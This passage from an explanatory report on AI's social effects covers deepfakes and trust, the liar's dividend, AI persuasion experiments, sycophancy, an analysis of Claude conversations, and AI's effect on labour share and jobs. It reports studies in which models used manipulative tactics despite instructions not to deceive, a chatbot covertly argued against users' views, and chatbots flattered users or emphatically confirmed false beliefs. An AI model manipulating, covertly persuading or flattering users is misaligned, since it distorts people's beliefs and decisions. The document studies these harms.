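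A newer experiment, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tracked people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. They showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones, then compared them with other readers. Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, fell by 0.1. That is a small drop, which would move an average reader from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th.

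Yet the same readers then visited the newspaper's website more, with daily visits rising by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers, which cut cancellations by about a third. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even if people trust it slightly less than before.

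The readers in the study already paid for a newspaper, so the result may not extend to people who don't rely on one. Campante and colleagues also measured the effect of thinking about AI fakes, not of encountering them. Someone reminded of AI fakes every week might lose far more trust, or might stop noticing the reminders.

In some settings, people barely consider whether a recording looks real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a tweet that attacked Sudan's army chief and included an AI-generated recording. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% attacked the source. Many people rejected the tweet because it clashed with their politics, and some believed the recording but disputed the caption's interpretation of it. If people in a civil war already judge evidence by who posted it, better fakes may not change their judgements much.

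### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people who have something to hide. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The excuse should become more believable as people learn more about deepfakes.

Political scientists tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician said something offensive. Some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a made-up reply claiming that the story was fake. The reply either stressed that nobody can tell what's true these days or blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each reply increased support for the politician compared with staying silent, in standard deviations.

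| The politician's reply | Scandal reported in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what's true | 0.17 | No clear gain in either of two experiments |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.21 | No clear gain in one experiment, 0.14 in the other |

These gains are fairly large for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either reply. Even supporters of the other party softened somewhat.

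But this is weak evidence that AI has made lying more rewarding. The excuse worked best against written stories, which people could invent long before AI, and mostly failed against video, where deepfakes ought to matter most. It worked better than an apology, but not clearly better than a plain denial, which politicians could always use. It also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In one of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

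The finding about video may well be out of date. The last experiments took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and convincing AI video has since become cheap and familiar. The one gain against video came that same month, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. Greater familiarity with deepfakes could explain the gain, but it also came just after an election, when people may have been keener to defend their own side. Researchers should repeat the video experiments.

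### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Generalised trust began falling in the US long before people were using AI chatbots. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew found the same share in 2023–24, after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, generalised trust rose over much of the same period. Trust in news in Britain also fell before ChatGPT, from about half of adults in 2015 to about a third in early 2022.

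An earlier decline in trust doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because a new cause can add to old ones. Researchers need a comparison group to separate AI's effect from those of other causes.

France might provide a rough comparison group. By March 2026, Google had added AI-written summaries to its search results in every market in the Digital News Report except France. Suppose, hypothetically, that trust in news fell by four points in Belgium after the summaries arrived and by three points in France over the same period. The estimated effect of the summaries would be 4 − 3 = 1 point. This assumes that trust would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two countries, but a French election or a Belgian scandal could easily change trust in one and not the other. The estimate also covers only the summaries, since French people still use chatbots and see the same fakes as everyone else.

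Random assignment would be better. A search company could switch its AI features on in some randomly chosen towns and leave them off in others for a year or more, while independent researchers surveyed residents of both. Randomizing whole towns would work better than randomizing individuals, because someone who never uses AI may still trust her neighbours less if AI has changed how those neighbours behave.

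The trial would have to be very large. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the share who trust others and d is the change that researchers want to detect. With p at 34% and d at one percentage point, this gives 16 × 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 0.01², or about 36,000 people per group. It would take more than that in practice, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other, though interviewing the same people before and after would help. Pew's June poll had 3,488 respondents. A one-point fall would mean more than two million American adults who no longer thought most people could be trusted, and an ordinary poll could easily miss it.

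### When is distrust a harm?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, has long argued that more trust is the wrong goal. People should trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't. Whether someone loses by distrusting a thing therefore depends on what the thing is like:

| | It deserves trust | It doesn't deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | They benefit from it | It can mislead or hurt them |
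| **People distrust it** | They lose something useful | They avoid the harm |

Much of the distrust in the surveys could belong in the bottom right-hand box. A user who doubts a chatbot that flatters her is better protected than one who believes it, and regulators were right to trust Cruise less after the 2023 crash. It may also be healthy for voters to distrust AI companies and demand outside checks on them. Poll results can't show whether the distrust is deserved, because they don't measure how the companies behave.

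Distrust of sound evidence is more harmful. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake evidence in court, warns that deepfakes weaken confidence in recordings generally and strain courts' methods for authenticating them. A juror who dismisses a genuine video of an assault because "anyone could have made that" may free a guilty person, even if no fake exists.

Whether more scepticism helps depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a woman watches 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake. She believes 90% of the real ones and 60% of the fakes, so she wrongly rejects 95 real videos and believes 30 fakes, a total of 125 mistakes. After reading a warning about deepfakes, she believes 80% of the real videos and 40% of the fakes, so she rejects 190 real videos and believes 20 fakes, a total of 210 mistakes. If half of the videos had been fake, the same warning would have reduced her mistakes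 from 350 to 300. With these numbers, the warning helps only if more than a third of the videos are fake, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Fakes probably make up well under a third of what people see. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of teaching people about generative AI, cites earlier research which found that people worry a lot about online misinformation but meet it less often than they commonly assume. That research predates the recent surge in AI-made material, so the share may have risen. A sensible test of any warning or lesson is whether people get better at telling real from fake, which requires showing them both. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) used both real and fake images, so a lesson that merely made people doubt everything would not look like a success.

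The distinction between being trusted and deserving trust also applies to institutions. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* concludes that AI could raise trust in public institutions, depending on how governments deploy, regulate and explain it. A tax office that used AI to answer letters quickly and correctly would deserve more trust than before. It might also gain trust, at least for a while, by using AI to give confident but wrong answers, and people would then be worse off than if they had distrusted it from the start.

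O'Neill's distinction also shows where the harm lies when people are right to become more suspicious. Suppose criminals start using AI to copy the voices of people's relatives. If a grandmother gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson, in tears and asking for money, it is now sensible for her to hang up, because most such calls come from thieves. But one day she may hang up on her real grandson. She is worse off than when she could believe a familiar voice, and persuading her to be more trusting would only make her easier to rob.

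## Does AI manipulate people at scale?

A single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, at least when researchers pay them to take part and tell the chatbot to persuade them. In the best test of everyday use so far, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed their minds. No one has shown that AI persuasion decided an election. Flattery may be the larger problem because chatbots do it without being told to, but its lasting effects are mostly unmeasured.

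### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. It could influence her in several ways:

- **Persuasion:** It argues against the idea, using figures on how many new restaurants close. She can check the figures and disagree.
- **Manipulation:** Its maker earns a commission on such investments, so it tells her that the offer ends tonight and that a real friend wouldn't hesitate. This works by rushing her and making her feel guilty.
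- **Sycophancy:** She sounds keen, so it calls the plan brilliant and leaves out the risks.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways manipulation can harm someone. The attempt to bypass a person's reasoning is a harm in itself, even if it fails. A harmful outcome occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it exploits people's liking for praise, but can do so without anyone having chosen what the user ends up believing.

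Akbulut and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Some participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning their support for a policy. Others read cards slanted toward the same goal. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies about policy contained one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% still contained one.

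On policy questions, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the more manipulative version did not change significantly more than the other. The extra manipulation was more effective on some questions about investments and health supplements. So the number of manipulative replies is a poor guide to a chatbot's influence.

### One conversation in an experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

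The conversations moved opinion an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. When they followed up with participants in the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people feared most, added less than half a point to the shift in opinion. Giving people more information worked better. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive.

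But as persuasiveness rose, accuracy tended to fall. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods didn't seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 20 supporting claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

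When false claims arrive faster than a listener can check them, she can't reason well about them, and this blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt it had made things up.

The researchers mainly wanted to compare AI with skilled humans. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters later had extra coaching, and when the researchers also limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over them disappeared. The limits cut the number of checkable claims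 in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Changing what people do may require different methods from changing their opinions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore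 gain more by using AI to rouse its supporters than to convert its opponents, although signing a petition takes very little effort.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, one group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

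| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point, possibly zero | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences that named basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no detectable effect. One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday worries about work and money, and they added a news story and suggested topics to make it come up more often. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Another reason is that a passing remark isn't very convincing. Even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

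An effect this small could still matter in a close vote, since one percentage point of ten million voters is 100,000 votes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points opposite to the intended direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction, which would mean between 160,000 votes lost and 370,000 gained. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people have firmer opinions.

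A determined company might be more persuasive. The researchers told their chatbot to be discreet and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade and keep using it for years. But pushing harder would have a downside, since users of the discreet version already rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

### Elections and campaigns

Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements for the US midterm elections of November 2026. They were worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Campaigns also used chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that this could lead to false information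 or to promises that a candidate never made.

General-purpose chatbots also spread some falsehoods. In October a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

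None of this shows how many votes changed. The cost of an advertisement doesn't show whether it convinced anyone, or whether AI made it more convincing. After the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remained open. Research on ordinary campaigning also gives reason for doubt. A 2018 review of 49 field experiments, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

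They also argue that political conversations with chatbots are too rare to give much opportunity for persuasion. In a sample of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from late September 2026, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small share of conversations can involve a large share of voters. If everyone had 200 conversations during a campaign and asked about the election in one of them, 0.5% of conversations would be about it. In a survey that Xinhua describes, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot.

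Competition between campaigns should limit the damage further. The experiments measured one persuader with nobody arguing back, but in an election both sides can use AI, and some of their effects may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this depends on who has access to the best models. Even with equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

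AI can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income. When Ahmed and his colleagues tested popular chatbots, the chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Researchers have also used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether chatbots leave the public better informed will depend heavily on what their makers train them to say.

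### Flattery and judgement

Competing messages offer less protection against sycophancy, because each user hears mainly their own side. Opinion polls may also miss its effects. If a husband and wife each consult a chatbot about the same argument and both come away surer of being right, their average opinion stays the same even though they now disagree more strongly.

The experiment on real quarrels by Cheng and colleagues was part of a larger study, in which they also compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

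In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute. On a seven-point scale, those who read a flattering answer rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a critical one. They were also 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The drop was 10% when people discussed their own quarrels. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effect.

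Flattery might also make people too certain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Some received feedback that fitted their guess, some feedback that challenged it, and others used an ordinary chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann cite research on this kind of task as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports one's existing beliefs.

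Conlon and Schwardmann's own results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

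The more flattering chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. People also became more confident after using the ordinary chatbot, and some of that confidence was justified because its advice made them more accurate.

The two studies may have found different effects because a chatbot has more to add in one setting than in the other. It can tell an investor something she didn't know about risk, even while flattering her. When a user describes a quarrel with her brother, the chatbot has only her account, and he isn't there to correct it. Users' preferences also differed between the studies. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering model, but Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-flattering one less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some validation but not want more and more of it.

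### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

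They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes:

- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms a user's conviction that her family and the government are stalking her.
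- **Distorted value judgements:** a user lets Claude decide whether his partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** a user asks what to text someone he is dating, sends Claude's words unchanged, and comes back for the next message.

One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For instance, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a moral question would be mild, while systematically handing moral decisions over to it would be severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

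Of the three types of severe potential, distorted beliefs were the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude seldom invented the false belief. More often, the user proposed it, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer.

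A low rate can still produce a large number. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Over a year that would be about 28 million conversations. The number of people affected could be smaller, because one user with a persistent delusion could account for hundreds of conversations. The rate also comes from Claude, and other chatbots may behave differently.

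Severe cases are so rare that small classification errors could greatly change the estimate. In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. In the researchers' checks, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure treats rating a moderate case as severe as a success. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the estimate too low.

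Even a correct label of severe potential shows only that harm was possible. A patient who relies on her doctor's judgement about drugs could be misled, but most patients are better off for the advice. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may have said exactly what he meant. Gomez and colleagues overlook the difference between possible and actual harm when they cite the figure for severe potential as evidence that harm is already happening.

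Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers think the true rates are higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. But the transcripts can't show what these users would have believed or done without Claude.

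The researchers looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. As the models improved, users may also have complained less about simple errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

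Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. They gave well below average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who have been misled usually don't know it, so a company that relies on their ratings could train its chatbot to mislead them more.

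## Is AI concentrating wealth?

Governments keep detailed records of who gets paid, so shifts in income are easier to spot than a misleading chatbot. American workers now receive a smaller share of national income than at any time in decades, and a handful of companies take most of the money that businesses spend on AI models. However, most of the fall in workers' share came before ChatGPT, and economists haven't established how much AI has added to it. The clearest warning sign is that firms are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work AI can do, though AI may be only part of the reason.

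### How it would work

The usual argument has five steps:

1. AI does some work more cheaply than people, so firms hire fewer people for it or pay them less.
2. Firms keep some of the savings as profit. Income moves from workers to the owners of capital, such as shares, buildings, machines and software.
3. People own very unequal amounts of capital, so most of the extra profit goes to those who were already rich.
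4. A leading AI model costs a fortune to build however many people use it, which favours a few large firms.
5. The owners invest part of their gains and own even more the following year.

Any of these steps can fail. AI may make workers so productive that firms want more of them, or competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but they didn't expect to cut their prices much. If they are right, most of the savings will go to owners or to the remaining staff.

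An invented example shows how much unequal ownership of capital matters. In an economy of 100 people with a total income of 100, the richest ten earn 30% of the wages and own 70% of the capital. When the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits) is 60%, the richest ten receive (0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × 40) = 46. If AI reduces the labour share to 50% and the other figures stay the same, they receive (0.3 × 50) + (0.7 × 50) = 50.

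| Total income of | Labour share 60% | Labour share 50% | Labour share 50%, economy 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richest ten | 46 | 50 | 60 |
| The other ninety | 54 | 50 | 60 |

The labour share fell by ten percentage points, but only four points of total income moved to the richest ten, because they lost some wages too and the other ninety own some capital. If everyone owned capital in proportion to their wages, no income would have moved between the two groups. The other ninety end up better off than before if AI makes the economy more than 8% larger, even though the gap between them and the richest ten has widened.

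Step 4 involves dividing the cost of building a model by the number of customers. If a model costs $1 billion to build and $1 a year to run for each user, a company with 100 million users has to recover $11 from each of them to break even after one year. A rival with 10 million users has to recover $101.

### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income people and companies earn from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

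The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share differently, covering businesses outside farming and counting part of self-employed people's income as pay. By that measure, the labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in that quarter (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

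Labour's share of income can fall even while pay rises. If pay grows by 4% in a year and total income grows by 6%, a labour share of 50.6% drops to 49.6%. Still, one percentage point of US income is more than $300 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 per worker.

AI is only one possible cause of the fall in the labour share. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists automation in general, globalisation and weaker unions, all of which began long before 2022. Gross income also includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Computers wear out faster than buildings, so the labour share can fall as firms buy more computers, without anyone making a larger profit.

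If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, it should have raised output per worker. Productivity has grown surprisingly well, but the economist Gregory Daco argues that the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

AI may also have reduced the labour share without replacing any workers. When a chip maker earns tens of billions of dollars from data centres, total profits in the economy rise. That part of the fall in the labour share might reverse if companies stopped building so many data centres.

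### Who owns the gains

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of American households held about 32% of household wealth in late 2025, up from about 23% in 1989. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT was released. But the richest 10% own close to 90% of the shares that households hold, so the wealth gap usually widens when AI companies' shares rise.

Much of the stock market's value is in a few companies. In October 2025 the chip designer Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Around then, seven technology companies made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These values depend on what investors expect the companies to earn, so some of this wealth could disappear if AI is less profitable than expected.

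Revenue is firmer evidence. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on language models in 2025. OpenAI's share had fallen from about half to 27% in two years. So the leading company can lose its position quickly, but OpenAI lost most of that share to other very large or well-funded companies.

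### Is AI replacing workers?

Four studies from 2026 are relevant to step 1. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026.

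Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs but were not dismissing more of them.

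Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% is easy to misread. The measure also counts a person twice if she takes a less exposed job instead of a more exposed one. If each kind of job would have had 100 young workers, but ten people take less exposed jobs instead of more exposed ones, the more exposed jobs have 90 workers and the less exposed jobs have 110. The gap is 18%, although nobody is out of work.

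Some details do suggest that AI is involved. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment held up or grew in those where they mostly use it for help with tasks. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Leaving out technology companies made little difference.

Other details make AI's role less certain:

- **Education:** when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18% to 9%. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the things universities teach.
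- **Earlier trends:** exposed jobs boomed at the start of the pandemic. They have since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs, but roughly 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
- **Other data:** for 2022–24, a national census survey puts the gap at about 2%, and possibly zero, compared with 13% in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration.

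In reply to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that blaming AI is a mistake. One rival explanation is that firms hired less because interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed their result. But their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

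Young people in France seem to have had a similar experience. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people left their jobs, too, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. For example, if a firm of 100 people used to hire 15 and lose 15 each year, and now hires and loses ten, it still has 100 employees, but there are five fewer openings a year for people looking for work.

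Statistics Canada was more sceptical, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency found that young Canadians may be having more trouble getting jobs, but that AI isn't necessarily the reason.

The largest estimate is that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI and whose partners include Microsoft and Anthropic. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

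The size of this gap depends heavily on the trend. The gap is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and an expected 33.4 million. If these jobs would have grown just 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend after 2019, the estimated gap would shrink by about half.

| | What they counted | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people in work, at firms that use ADP | Young people in less exposed occupations |
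| Bergeaud and colleagues | Young people's permanent hires; total employment at heavy users of AI | Hires in less exposed occupations; employment at other firms |
| Burning Glass Institute | All white-collar jobs | The trend of 2005–19 |

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Young people can find it much harder to get hired while total employment barely changes, because they are a small part of the workforce and most employees stay in the same job from one year to the next. The comparisons also have opposite weaknesses. Measuring against an old trend counts everything that has changed since 2019, whether or not AI caused it. Comparing occupations removes whatever affected all of them equally, such as a weak economy, but it would also hide any harm AI did to the whole labour market.

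The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that economists can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly. None of the four studies tracked what firms did with the wages they saved by employing fewer people. A firm that hires fewer graduates might pay its shareholders more, raise its other employees' pay or lower its prices.

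### Gains for workers and users

There is also evidence that AI helps firms grow. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' sales and employment increased after they adopted AI, although employment fell where firms used it for administrative work. In a Banque de France (2026) survey, euro-area manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected faster employment growth. But firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway. They may also take customers from rivals, and any resulting job cuts at those rivals wouldn't appear in a study of adopters.

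Among people who already have jobs, AI has often helped the least skilled most. Brynjolfsson and two other economists studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average and by about 30% among the least skilled. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. But in a trial with small businesses in Kenya, AI advice raised profits and revenues at those already doing well and lowered them at struggling ones.

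Brynjolfsson and colleagues later found fewer young people working in some occupations, including customer support. AI may help beginners do the job well and still reduce the number of beginners a firm needs. The experiments measured only the effect on how well beginners did the job.

Falling prices are the other main reason for optimism. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the cost of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. If rivals can soon offer the same quality for a fraction of the price, much of the benefit will go to customers. This weakens step 4, but less so for the newest models, which earn the leading companies much of their money.

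Income statistics miss most of the benefit people get from a free or cheap chatbot. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure it by finding out how much Americans would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, or nearly $100 billion a year across 82 million users. That was far more than AI companies were earning from those users, and equal to about a third of one percent of national income. The estimate probably overstates the gain to society, because some people want AI mainly to keep up with others who have it. A job applicant might want a lot of money to give up using AI for her cover letters, but be just as happy if no applicant had it.

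### When is inequality a harm?

Suppose AI doubles the incomes of the richest 1% and raises everyone else's by 10%. Some people would call this bad because the gap has widened, and others would say that nobody has lost anything. Data can't settle that disagreement. But if the wider gap later makes the other 99% worse off, both sides can agree that it does harm. The gap might make them worse off in at least three ways.

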